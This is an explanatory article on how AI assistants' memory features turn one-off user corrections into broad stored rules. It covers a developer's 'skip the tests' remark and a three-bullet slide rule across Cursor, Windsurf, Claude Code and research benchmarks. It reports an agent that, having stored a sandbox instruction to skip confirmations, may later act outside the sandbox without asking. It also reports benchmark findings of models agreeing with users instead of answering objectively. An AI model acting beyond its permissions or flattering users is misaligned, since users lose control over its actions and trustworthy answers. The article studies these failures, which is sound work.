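The complaints are compatible with OpenAI's reported improvement in following preferences. OpenAI's example is a vegetarian who should get vegetarian meal suggestions, a preference that a summary can preserve in one word. For the user whose company allows only three bullets on any slide, the summary has to keep both the number and the restriction to slides. If that user had deliberately saved the rule and the summary shortened it to "prefers concise presentations", ChatGPT could put five bullets on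 the next slide.

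## How Cursor and Windsurf turn corrections into rules

Coding agents, which edit a project's files and run commands, get many corrections that apply to only one piece of work. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a script to copy old customer records into a new database. The agent writes it and starts on tests to check that it works. The developer types, "Skip the tests here, this script gets deleted tomorrow." The agent skips them, and the tool stores "User does not want tests". A month later, the developer asks the agent to change how the company's website calculates refunds, and the agent delivers the change without a test.

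The user gave this remark a clear scope, unlike the slide remark. "Here" limits it to the script, and the reason shows when it will stop applying. The error is therefore in what the tool stored and where it used it.

Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, offered automatic memories that could turn a correction into a rule. Cursor withdrew its version in November 2025. Windsurf became Devin Desktop in June 2026, and its new default agent keeps no memories between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still writes memories from corrections.

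### Cursor's two write paths

Cursor's August 2025 documentation defined memories as "automatically generated rules based on your conversations in Chat". By that definition, any remark that Cursor saved as a memory became a rule.

Cursor had two ways of creating memories. In the first, which it called the sidecar approach, a second model processed the conversation and extracted memories in the background. In the second, the agent wrote the memory itself through a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The agent could do this when the user asked it to remember something, or when information seemed important for future sessions.

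Either path could have produced the tests rule. The developer never asked Cursor to remember anything, but both the sidecar and the agent could create memories without a request. The sidecar may have been the more likely source because its only job was to find memories, though this is speculation.

In *0.51*, a discussion on Cursor's forum about an early version of the feature, a staff member explained that Cursor kept memories on its own servers and indexed them so that it could choose which of possibly hundreds to include in each prompt. This selection would rarely exclude the tests rule, which seems relevant to almost any request for code.

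### Approval, and a memory in the wrong project

Cursor 1.2, released in July 2025, let users review memories before Cursor used them. According to Cursor Fan's *Cursor 1.2* (2025), an unofficial copy of the release notes, Cursor introduced approvals for memories generated in the background "to preserve trust". The forum announcement, *Cursor 1.2*, describes users editing and approving memories in general, so it is unclear whether the agent's own tool calls also needed approval. A reply in another forum thread, *Cursor v1.2*, pointed out that users could also switch off automatic memories.

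With approval, the developer could have rejected "User does not want tests" or changed it to "No tests for the record-copying script". But a user who approves a sentence also accepts the tasks it will apply to, and can only guess which ones those are. Cursor's documentation described memories as "scoped to your project", but a participant in the *0.51* thread quoted the setting that controlled them as creating "user rules", a category that Cursor kept separate from project rules.

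In *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project*, a forum user reported that the one-project limit on Cursor's memories did not hold. The user found many project-specific memories in Cursor's settings and saw the same list whichever project was open. Cursor had written these memories, and the user had approved them when asked. The user had also been wondering why Cursor kept trying to use SQLite, which belonged to a different project, in a project built on SQL Server.

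The list alone doesn't prove that Cursor applied the memories everywhere, since a settings page could list every memory while the agent received only those for the open project. The SQLite problem is stronger evidence, but the user inferred its cause and did not show that the agent had received the memory. The only other participant agreed that something was wrong, and nobody from Cursor replied.

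If the user was right, approval had failed, and careful reading would not have prevented it. "This project uses SQLite" is true, and someone approving it has no reason to suspect that it will appear in other projects. The user had tried to write a rule that would make the agent ask whether each new rule or memory should apply globally or only to the project. Cursor's approval step apparently did not include that question.

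Other users had the opposite problem. In *Memories and rules*, a user on a July 2025 version said they had given up on writing rules because the agent never followed them, and hoped memories would work better. Cursor created two memories in a new project, but the agent immediately ignored both, and the user found the same behaviour in older projects. An agent like this might never act on the tests rule, but it would also ignore "Add a test to every bug fix".

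### Whether Cursor still has memories

Cursor's memories were already unreliable before the removal. In *Agents have lost access to memory capability*, one user complained that for months memories had failed to persist. Another, on a version built in mid-November 2025, found that the agent could read old memories but not save new ones, because the tool for writing them was missing. Cursor staff called this a known, recurring issue. The user then upgraded to version 2.1.17, and the memories disappeared from the settings.

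Staff confirmed in *Memories not showing* that Cursor had removed the feature from that version onwards. In *Are my memories gone?* (2025), they called the removal intentional but gave no reason, and advised users to export their memories to a file and copy the contents into their rules. The user who started that thread had created a memory every time the agent made a mistake, and all of them had disappeared. After moving them into rule files, the user could see why Cursor might have dropped the feature, since memories and rules were almost the same.

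Removing the feature did not always delete the memories it had stored. In *Can't clear memories*, a user on a December 2025 version reported that the agent still had access to 32 memories, although the screen for deleting them was gone. Staff suggested telling the agent to delete them all. Another user, who had been starting each chat by telling the agent not to use its memories, tried this. The agent replied that it had no tool for deleting them, even though it could list them all. Reinstalling version 2.0.77, deleting the memories there and updating again worked. If the tests rule had been among those 32 memories, the agent could have skipped tests because of an entry the developer could no longer see in the settings.

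Staff statements also conflicted. In *Memory tool dissapeared*, a thread about a January 2026 version, a staff member wrote that Cursor had removed only the management screen and that the feature still worked. The user replied that the agent could not find a memory tool, and another participant said their agent had not used memories for months. These reports suggest that Cursor had removed the feature itself, although an agent can be wrong about its own tools. In mid-2026, the programming site Real Python described rules, plugins, skills and several other ways to customise Cursor, but did not mention memories.

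Cursor no longer appears to offer automatic memories, although some old entries remained after the feature ended. It still has rules, and users decide what goes into them. In 2025, users could also run a command to have Cursor generate rules from a chat, according to Cursor's *Project Rules*. A developer would have little reason to run that command after a remark about a script needed for only one day.

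### Windsurf's memories and its rules

Windsurf's agent, Cascade, can also write memories on its own. Windsurf's *Memories & Rules* explains that Cascade stores a memory when it encounters context that it "believes is useful to remember". Users can also ask for one. Windsurf keeps these memories on the user's machine and ties them to the workspace, the folder or group of folders open in the editor. Cascade retrieves memories it judges relevant, but it cannot use those from another workspace.

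The same model thus decides what to store as a memory and, later, whether to retrieve it. Windsurf described no approval step between the two decisions, though users could open and edit a memory. The second decision could correct a mistake in the first, but, as with the slide note, only if the memory's wording shows when it applies. During the refund task, Cascade would probably ignore "No tests for the record-copying script" but retrieve "User does not want tests".

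Windsurf recommended memories for "one-off facts" and rules for telling Cascade how to behave. Its example of a rule was "use bun, not npm", which tells Cascade which tool to use to install software packages. By this division, the tests note should have been a rule, because it tells Cascade how to behave. But Cascade stored information as a memory if it seemed useful, and an instruction about behaviour can seem as useful as a fact.

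Users wrote the rules themselves. A global rules file applied in every workspace, while each workspace rule had an activation mode that determined when Cascade received it. The last column below gives example rules about tests.

| Activation mode | When Cascade receives the rule | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | With every message | "Add a test to every bug fix" |
| Glob | When it reads or edits a file whose name or location matches a pattern | "Write no tests", for files in a folder of temporary scripts |
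| Model decision | Cascade always sees a description and opens the full rule if it seems relevant | Instructions for testing database changes |
| Manual | When the user types the rule's name | "Skip tests for this task" |

The second and fourth modes would suit what the developer wanted. A rule for the temporary folder would not apply to the refund code, and a manual rule would do nothing until the developer invoked it. An automatic memory had no such setting, so its scope depended on the workspace, its wording and whether Cascade treated it as relevant.

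### What Devin Desktop remembers

Cognition, which now runs Windsurf, renamed the editor Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026 and planned to support Cascade through 1 July, according to OraCore's *Devin Desktop unifies Windsurf with agent control*. In July, Cognition's *Memories & Rules* used the new name but still described Cascade's memories in the same terms.

The editor's main agent is now Devin Local. Cognition's *Controls* states that this agent "does not persist memories between sessions". The remark about tests would therefore be lost when the session ended, unless someone saved it in a rule or a skill (a folder of instructions that the agent opens when the skill's description fits the task). Cognition now documents rules, skills, plugins and hooks as ways to customise Devin Local, but no automatic memories. Cognition's *Devin Local* explains that new tabs open with this agent unless the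 user has chosen another. The same page tells administrators how to disable "the legacy Cascade agent", so some organisations may still have Cascade.

Losing the old memories would also lose any lasting preferences among them. Cognition's *Devin Local Agent* therefore points former Cascade users to a migration wizard that transfers their memories, and *Controls* advises them to turn "critical memories" into skills. Developers can use the migration to review what Cascade stored. A developer who migrates everything without reading it could preserve the tests rule as a skill.

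Cognition also has a cloud agent, called Devin, which runs on the company's servers and does keep information between sessions. Its Knowledge feature suggested items to remember based on the user's feedback in chat, and the user could edit, regenerate or dismiss each one. Every item needed a trigger description, which Devin used to decide when to retrieve it. Users could also tie an item to one repository (a software project's files and their history) or to all of them. The trigger and repository setting could supply some of the scope missing from "User does not want tests".

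By default, however, new Knowledge items belonged to the whole organisation. If the developer had saved the tests rule and tied it to the repository, Devin would have followed it in that repository for colleagues who didn't know about the script, unless they disabled it for their own sessions. Cognition is now retiring Knowledge and converting existing items into skills.

Devin still has some memory. A 6 November entry in Cognition's release notes, *2026* (2026), mentions a "Memory" tab in Devin's settings. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes an incident-handling feature with which Devin remembers past investigations and how a team prefers to route issues.

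### What Claude Code writes and what the user writes

In Claude Code, users write their instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, while Claude, the model, saves its own notes in separate files. Anthropic calls this feature auto memory, and it is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. Claude saves four kinds of notes. One kind, "feedback", covers corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. The others record facts about the user, the state of the project and where to find outside information.

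Claude saves what it thinks would be useful in a future conversation, unless it can work it out from the code or CLAUDE.md already contains it. The user's wish to skip tests appears in neither place, so Claude has to judge whether it would be useful later. A model that reads "this script gets deleted tomorrow" should conclude that it wouldn't be. Research systems such as *TellOnce* sort corrections by scope before saving them, but Claude Code doesn't appear to have a separate step for this.

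Anthropic recommends a stricter test for CLAUDE.md: users should add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves retyping a correction from the previous session. A one-off correction would rarely qualify. Anthropic sets no such requirement for auto memory, so Claude can save a correction after a user makes it once.

The way Claude Code loads these notes could also separate a correction from its reason. Each memory has its own file, listed in an index called MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every session, but Claude opens the individual files only when it needs them. One of Anthropic's sample file names is "feedback_testing.md". If that file explained that the script was temporary but its line in the index read "User does not want tests", Claude would see the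 rule in every session and the explanation only if it opened the file. When the index nears its limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to keep one line per entry and move the detail elsewhere.

Claude Code saves memories without asking for approval, but it displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and users can open, edit or delete the files through a command. It also adds a last-modified time to memory files written in the standard format. The date could make Claude more cautious about an old note, but Claude can't tell from it that the script is gone. Claude Code eventually deletes old conversation transcripts but keeps the memory files, so the rule can outlast the only full record of what the developer said.

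A written instruction may not override the rule either. Claude Code gives the model both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context, which the model tries to follow but may not. Anthropic warns that when two instructions in CLAUDE.md files conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The same could happen if an instruction in CLAUDE.md required tests but a memory recorded that the user doesn't want them.

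### What a workspace boundary prevents

Windsurf tied memories to a workspace, Cursor was supposed to tie them to a project, and Claude Code ties them to a repository. When this limit works, the tests rule does not apply to the developer's other projects. This matters most for developers with several clients, because a rule saved while writing one client's temporary script would otherwise affect code for all of them.

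The same boundary keeps preferences from carrying over to other repositories. If a developer tells Claude Code to "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves this only in the current repository's memory. Even notes about the user's role and working habits are stored by project. To apply a preference everywhere, the developer has to write it in a personal CLAUDE.md file or rules folder. What a user considers one project may also span several repositories. The Cursor user with the SQLite problem had a client whose work was split across two related repositories.

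A memory limited to one project can still affect other people. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps memories within one repository but shares them among the people who work there. According to GitHub (2026), only contributors with write access can cause Copilot to create a memory, but anyone with read access can start a task that uses it. In GitHub's example, one agent learns how the project names its log files, and another verifies this before following the convention. An agent can check a naming convention against the code, but the code won't show whether a developer wanted tests. If Copilot stored the tests rule, "User" could also mean someone other than the person giving the next task.

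A rule limited to one project still applies everywhere in that project. In Claude Code, every folder of a repository shares one memory, so a temporary script and the refund code fall under the same rules. Some companies keep nearly all their software in a single repository, so the project limit excludes almost nothing. A remark the developer meant for one file on one day then applies to every later task in the repository until someone deletes the stored rule.

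## How the circumstances drop out of a stored correction

Suppose a user explains that their company allows only three bullets per slide, and the assistant stores this rule. Storing it was right, but the detail that it applies only to slides can still be lost. This can happen when the system rewords the remark, merges the entry with others, or replaces the whole entry because the user asked for a single exception.

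### From an event to a trait

In many memory systems, an extraction model reads the conversation and writes short statements for later use. When a user asks for three bullets on one slide, the model may write "Prefers three bullets" rather than "Asked for three bullets on this slide". This turns a single request into a trait of the user and leaves out the occasion. A model instructed to write compact, reusable notes is more likely to choose the trait because it is shorter and seems useful for more tasks.

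*MemFail* measures how well memory systems retain conditions at this step. One of its tests uses short essays about a person, pet or fictional character who does something only under a certain condition. In one essay, Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. After the memory system processes the essay, a separate model uses the stored memories to answer whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the system kept only "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the model will probably answer incorrectly. The researchers chose questions that common sense alone can't answer.

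The test has an easy and a hard version, each with 100 questions. In the easy version, one sentence contains the whole rule. In the hard version, one sentence describes the habit, another describes the circumstances, and a third loosely connects them, with unrelated sentences in between. Real corrections often resemble the hard version. A user may mention the slide when asking for a draft and complain about the draft's length several messages later, so the extraction model has to connect the complaint to the slide.

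An AI judge then checks whether the system stored the information, preserved its critical details and retrieved it, and whether the answering model used it correctly. The judge records a summary error if the system stored the rule but dropped its condition or made it less exact, such as by changing "after 5pm" to "in the evening" or "when raining" to "in bad weather". By this standard, "User prefers answers in three bullets" would be a summary error for the user with the company rule.

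All four systems the researchers tested (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) compressed the hard essays too much, either changing the meaning or removing precise details. In one case, a character named Thorne built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved memories included the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked about a day when his motivation was 5 out of 10, the model answered that Thorne probably wouldn't start a new automaton but might tinker.

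A lost condition can also make a model too cautious. In one example, a cat named Mochi took a toy mouse to the laundry basket after chasing a laser pointer for five uninterrupted minutes, but the system lost the five-minute condition. The model then rated Mochi only very likely to take the toy to the basket after a six-minute chase, when the correct answer was yes. Similarly, an assistant that remembers "sometimes wants three bullets" might fail to apply the company's rule to a slide.

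The four systems had different strengths. StructMem, which stores a graph of people, things and their relations, did well on conditions but poorly at finding several separate preferences. Mem0, which extracts individual facts, did the opposite. It recorded short statements accurately but missed many details in long texts. A-MEM writes longer descriptive notes, which reduced summary errors but took up far more of the model's input.

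To validate the judge, the researchers also graded 364 memories by hand, pooled from different tests and systems. The systems had failed to store 56 of them, and 52 of the 308 they did store (about one in six) had lost important details. The researchers designed the tests to provoke errors, so this rate doesn't estimate everyday use. The material was also artificial and described characters' habits instead of corrections to an assistant.

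A more capable extraction model did not generally solve the problem, and accuracy fell in some tests. Longer memories helped with the hard conditions. Retrieving more memories made little difference where summary errors were the main cause, presumably because the missing condition was no longer stored. These results suggest that the length and form of an entry matter more than the capability of the model that writes it. "Three bullets on slides" is only two words longer than "three bullets", but a system that favors short entries may still drop those words.

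### The benefit of generalizing

Some systems remove the circumstances on purpose, because a lesson tied to one paragraph of one text is of little use for the next. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes a writing agent that keeps files of notes on the feedback it receives. Before each task, the agent lists its files, chooses the relevant ones by name and reads them. Afterwards, it can create a file or edit an existing one.

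The agent in Gallego's example is instructed to "remember the aim is generalization, not focusing on concrete examples" and to prefer a file name such as "research_notes.txt" over one that identifies a particular task. When a critic complains that the second paragraph lacks synesthetic language, which mixes the senses, the agent turns the complaint into a key principle for future writing, to prioritise "colors that sound, sounds that taste".

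Gallego tested the design on 42 scenarios in five categories, including creative writing, analysis and ethical reasoning. In each category, an AI evaluator gave feedback based on a separate scoring guide that the agent could not see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each worked through three related tasks per category. After two rounds of feedback, the agents with memory on average matched or exceeded a method in which the model criticised and rewrote every answer against the guide. They also cost much less to run, because they could reuse their notes without a new round of criticism.

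Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed 12 tasks from different categories in random order. On the final tasks of each category, it averaged 0.78 with memory and feedback and 0.52 without either. By the end it had written eight memory files rather than merging everything into one list of principles. The file names could have preserved part of the scope. Three bullets in a file called "slide_notes.txt" would be less likely to affect a mortgage comparison than the same bullets in a general list of user preferences.

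These results show that an agent can learn a great deal from single criticisms, but generalizing was safe in this test. All tasks in a category used the same scoring guide, so a criticism of one was likely to be relevant to the next, and none of the feedback was meant for one text only. Gallego also compared the agent with one that received no feedback, not with one that stored the feedback word for word, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from generalizing and how much from just having the feedback.

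An agent following the same instructions could store "Too long, cut it to three bullets" as "Key principle: use three bullets", whether the user was applying a company rule or fixing one crowded slide. The stored principle would help the first user on every later slide, but it would be a mistake for the second.

### When several narrow entries become one

Even if the extraction model preserves the circumstances, a later consolidation pass can remove them. Suppose an assistant has stored three accurate entries:

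- "Wanted three bullets on a slide for managers"
- "Asked for a shorter email to a client"
- "Wanted a recipe without the introduction"

The system might replace them with "User prefers short answers". None of the original entries applied to mortgage comparisons, but the merged one does.

The rule of scope non-expansion from the survey *Always-On Agents* can be written for this case as:

scope(merged entry) ⊆ scope(entry 1) ∪ scope(entry 2) ∪ scope(entry 3)

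A merged entry may apply only where at least one of the original entries applied. "Keep slides for managers, emails to clients and recipes short" meets this requirement, but "User prefers short answers" also covers situations that none of the originals did.

The broader entry may still be correct. Similar complaints about three kinds of task are fairly good evidence of a general preference, and a strict ban on widening entries would prevent the assistant from learning it. But if the system deletes the original entries after merging them, no record remains of whether the general preference came from three kinds of task or from one cramped slide template. Repeated merging adds to the risk, because "short slides" and "short emails" might become "concise work documents" in one pass and "concise answers" in the next. ChatGPT's continually rewritten memory summary could gradually widen a preference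 in this way.

Few direct measurements of this kind of merging exist. The closest is a second *MemFail* test, which covers 100 categories of preference with two to five preferences in each. For example, a user mentions a fedora for a classic look, a beanie for cold days and a bucket hat for sunny weekends, each in a separate conversation. The user later asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a good answer needs all three.

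Most failures in this test occurred because the systems did not retrieve all the relevant preferences, not because they had merged them. That is mildly reassuring, but the systems had little to merge, with at most five short statements on a subject. An assistant used daily for a year may have dozens of remarks about length. The judge also counts merging and other overgeneralization as the same error, so the test gives no separate rate for merging.

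*DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, provides indirect evidence. It classifies each wrong answer by cause, based on the evidence the memory system supplied. One system, MemoryOS, condenses many records into a multi-level summary. On one task, irrelevant evidence accounted for 29% of its failures, compared with 23% to 24% for the other systems. On another, it accounted for 40%, compared with 35% to 37%. The researchers attribute this to MemoryOS retrieving an abstract summary when the question requires a specific record. The differences are small, and the systems also differ in other ways. The questions did not test whether a correction applied to a new situation, but an assistant that retrieves "prefers concise work documents" instead of the entry about the slide has a similar problem.

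### When an exception replaces the rule

The user with the company rule might one day say, "Use five bullets on this slide, it's only for the appendix." A system that allows one entry per preference may treat this as a change of mind and replace "three bullets on slides" with "five bullets on slides". That single memory write makes both errors, keeping a one-off correction and losing a lasting preference. The next ordinary slide would break the company's rule.

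The system must sometimes replace old entries, because users change their minds. If the company raised its limit to five, for example, the new instruction should replace the old one.

In *LifeFuse-Mem*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this failure "temporary overwrite". In their example, an agent must normally ask the user before taking any external action. While debugging in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the user tells it to skip the confirmations. If the agent stores this instruction as a lasting change, it may later act outside the sandbox without asking.

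Their method does not store sentences. It adds a small memory to the language model, consisting of grids of numbers that change as the model reads. Each grid has eight rows. LifeFuse-Mem leaves four open to all new information and protects the other four, so that they mainly hold lasting information. For each token, or piece of text, it estimates a value ρ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the information is permanent. A factor a then controls how strongly the token can change each row:

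a = 1 for the four open rows

a = ρ for the four protected rows

A temporary instruction with ρ close to 0 can therefore change the open rows while leaving the protected ones almost untouched. The model learns to estimate ρ from training examples already labeled "permanent" or "temporary".

The researchers tested this in 1,000 episodes. In phase A, the model read permanent facts. In phase B, it read temporary facts that contradicted some of them. It then answered questions about both. To separate overwriting from a failure to learn the facts at all, Zhao and colleagues calculated retention only for contradicted facts that the model had answered correctly after phase A:

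retention = facts answered correctly after both phases / facts answered correctly after phase A

The overwrite rate is the share of these facts for which the model later gave a temporary answer. It equals 100% minus retention in this test, because every wrong option was a temporary answer.

In the test, the system also received the starting point of phase B and the type of each question (permanent or temporary information). For questions about permanent information, LifeFuse-Mem combined a copy of the memory saved before phase B, weighted 0.7, with a version containing the current open rows and the earlier protected rows, weighted 0.3. The table compares its overwrite rate with those of three other methods on two small language models, and with its own rate when training did not use the labels to teach it ρ.

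| Method | Overwrite rate, Qwen3-4B | Overwrite rate, SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Mem | 38.97% | 38.86% |
| Titans | 41.98% | 38.29% |
| δ-Mem | 42.28% | 39.73% |
| LifeFuse-Mem | 36.29% | 30.61% |
| LifeFuse-Mem, no label training for ρ | 41.32% | 40.55% |

LifeFuse-Mem had the lowest overwrite rate on both models, but it depended heavily on the labels. Without them (last row), it lost most of its advantage over δ-Mem on Qwen3-4B and all of it on SmolLM3-3B. For a real correction like the slide remark, the assistant would first have to work out the label itself, a problem Zhao and colleagues do not claim to solve.

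With every method, the models answered only about 20% of all permanent questions correctly after phase B. Guessing would produce about the same score on the questions used to measure overwriting, which had five options. Some of the facts that counted as learned after phase A may have been lucky guesses. If so, higher retention partly reflects more stable answers rather than better memory. The experiment supports keeping temporary and lasting information apart, but it doesn't show that the method would make an assistant's memory reliable.

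A text-based system could achieve a similar separation more simply by leaving "three bullets on slides" in place and adding "five bullets on the appendix slide" as an exception, but it would still have to recognise the request as an exception.

### Why a trait sounds broader than its evidence

Research on generic statements helps explain why rewording can do so much harm. A generic statement, such as "Birds lay eggs", describes a category without specifying how many of its members the description fits. In *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) studied how people judge and interpret such statements, using invented animals so that participants could not rely on existing knowledge.

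Some participants learned what percentage of the animals had a feature, such as that 30% of "lorches" had purple feathers, and judged whether the generic statement "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others read the statement and estimated how many lorches had purple feathers. The first group often accepted the statement even when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feature, but the second group took it to mean that nearly all of them did.

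"User prefers answers in three bullets" has a similar form, but it generalizes over occasions instead of animals, and it does not say how many. An extraction model might write it after the user corrects one slide, and the model that later reads it might apply it to nearly every answer. This is an inference from the research, which studied people, not language models. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, and the explanation is consistent with Cahyono's finding that a single line about short answers led models to omit important information.

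An accuracy check would catch the loss of circumstances only if it covered how many of the user's later requests the stored correction would affect and whether the conversation supports applying it that widely.

### Three ways to store the slide remark

The original remark, "Too long, cut it to three bullets", could become any of these entries:

- **Trait:** "User prefers answers in three bullets."
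- **Event:** "On 3 March, the user found a paragraph on a presentation slide too long and asked for three bullets."
- **Conditional rule:** "Use three bullets on presentation slides only."

The table shows what a model that follows each entry sensibly would do with four later requests.

| Later request | Trait | Event | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another slide in the same presentation | Uses three bullets | Probably uses three bullets | Uses three bullets |
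| A slide in an unrelated presentation | Uses three bullets | Has to judge whether the slides are similar | Uses three bullets |
| An email to a colleague | Uses three bullets | Probably ignores the entry | Ignores the entry |
| A detailed mortgage comparison | Uses three bullets and may omit important terms | Ignores the entry | Ignores the entry |

The conditional rule suits the user with the company policy, because it applies to every slide and nothing else. But the remark didn't state that condition, and an extraction model that invents a condition can be as wrong as one that drops a real one. The rule would wrongly exclude emails for a user who reads everything on a phone.

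A stored correction can also lose the word "only." In a *MemFail* example, a dog named Nacho barked at passersby only from an upstairs balcony, but the retrieved memories recorded that he "usually" began there. When the question placed him downstairs by the front door, the model predicted that he would probably bark anyway, perhaps after running upstairs. *MemFail* attributes the error to the model's reasoning because the memories mentioned the balcony, but "usually" also allowed for barking elsewhere. Similarly, "Often wants three bullets on slides" would leave open what the user wants in an email.

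Storing a correction as an event requires the fewest assumptions, but it takes up more space, and the model has to judge each time whether the new request is similar enough for the correction to apply. If the correction reflects a company policy, a cautious model might keep treating the rule as a one-time event. Memory formats with separate fields for scope are meant to combine the precision of an event with the clarity of a rule.

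Recording the event instead of only the trait also makes the memory easier to revise. The entry still shows that the first complaint was about a slide, so the assistant can compare it with the user's next complaint before writing a rule.

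## What a wrongly stored rule does to later answers

The stored note "User prefers answers in three bullets" can spoil the mortgage comparison only if the system passes it to the model and the model follows it.

### How a stored rule reaches the model

Many assistants put every memory into every conversation. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for the misuse of long-term memories, write the model's input as:

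p = [M ‖ q]

Here ‖ joins the whole memory store M to the request q without filtering, so the model receives the three-bullet note with the mortgage question, a question about a rash and a request for a bedtime story. Only the model's judgement can keep the note from affecting the answers.

Other systems retrieve a few memories for each request. They typically turn the request and each memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and pick the memories closest to the request. The system returns its best matches even when none is good, so it can retrieve an irrelevant rule. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, the memory systems in *OP-Bench* still retrieved many entries, most with low similarity. The *COUNTERMEM* tests showed that a close match can mislead too.

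Stricter retrieval blocks irrelevant memories but can also make models miss helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity for retrieving a memory from 0% to 60%. The rate at which irrelevant memories distorted answers fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories reduced distortion less, from 50% to 31%, but missed helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

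A strict similarity threshold might exclude the three-bullet note when the user asks the mortgage question, since the two share no subject. But a model choosing which memories to use could easily include it, because the note is about answers and every request calls for one.

### Judging when a preference applies

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which preferences are relevant to a request. In their benchmark, RPEval, the model should either ignore the preference, support it alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the assistant should ignore the preference.

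GPT-4.1 generated everyday requests, then preferences to fit each treatment. People checked over 1,000 of these pairs, and 953 made up the final test set. In a harder version, each request came with several preferences, some or all of them irrelevant. The researchers explicitly told all four models to judge whether the preferences applied.

| | Ignored a single irrelevant preference | Judged each of several preferences correctly | Judged all of them correctly |
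|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 39% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 39% | 2% |

The paper's gap of about 40% comes from the middle column, where the best model scored 56% and people scored 93%. The difference is 37 percentage points, or 40% of the human score. Choosing the treatment by similarity score was even less accurate. With one preference per request, it was right in 36% of cases, barely better than guessing among three options.

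When the models wrote full answers, they rarely neglected a relevant preference. Far more often, they limited the answer to what the preference suggested or added unnecessary suggestions based on it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to reuse words already in the input. In the one example they analyze, a user who enjoys lively reunions at home asks for a Valentine's gift for a moody cat. Including the preference in the input made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more probable in the answer.

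The researchers also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the small Qwen model did worst of all. The correct treatments are also matters of judgement, and the researchers accept that no perfectly objective standard exists.

### Reading the request as evidence

The remedy they propose, RP-Reasoner, asks what the user's wording reveals about whether the preference should count. It follows Bayes' rule:

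P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Here, i is one of the three treatments, q is the request and m is the stored preferences. The first factor on the right is the probability that a user who wanted treatment i would have phrased the request this way. The second is the probability that someone with these preferences would want that treatment. Language models can't estimate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner has the model rank the treatments on each factor, adds the two ranks and picks the treatment with the lowest total.

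This would probably have kept the mortgage comparison detailed, because a user who wanted three bullets would be unlikely to ask for detail. If the user had typed only "Compare these two mortgages", the wording would fit a request for either three bullets or a detailed answer, since people leave out what they expect the assistant to know. The ranking would then depend on the second factor, which RP-Reasoner works out from the stored preference, so a wrong preference would produce a wrong ranking.

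RP-Reasoner raised the share of individual preferences that GPT-5 judged correctly from 40% to 70%, and raised GPT-4.1's share from 50% to 63%. Humans judged 93% correctly. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on failures collected from a large commercial assistant and report resolving about 80% of them. By their strictest measure, it handled every preference properly in 73% of these cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. With only an instruction to check whether memories were relevant, the figure fell to 13%, so a warning in the prompt is not a dependable fix.

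### Answers to unrelated questions

The 1,700 questions in *OP-Bench* draw on long dialogues involving 20 users. For example, if a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the answer should not mention cooking.

Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on such fully unrelated questions. Its score fell to 77.6 with a simple system that retrieves past text and to 38.0 with MemU, which builds summaries of the user. MEMOS answered questions about the user's past better than any other tested system, with 78% correct against 49% for simple retrieval, but it scored only 42.7 on the unrelated questions.

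These scores are better evidence about over-application than the benchmark's overall results. Just over half of the benchmark's questions measure whether answers to related questions become too alike, and others measure whether the model agrees with the user too readily. Some attempted remedies raised the overall score by up to 20% but reduced recall by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised the overall score by at most 6.7%.

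Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases, memories about one area of life, such as education, should not have affected the answer to a question about another, such as health. The median model failed 53% of these cases, with failure rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Another 200 cases tested whether a stored belief or trait would lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The median failure rate on these was 98%.

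Neither median estimates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers used a search that favoured combinations of memory and question likely to make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers went wrong. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. Many of the failures therefore depended on a misleading link between the memory and the question, such as a shared theme or phrase. A rule about the form of answers may cause failures without such a link, because it appears to apply to any subject.

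### What users think of the results

Users may like an answer that follows a stored preference even when doing so counts as an error under a benchmark. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) therefore had 87 users judge answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Each participant also supplied a memory profile, which they could edit. For each request, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without, and the participant chose between them.

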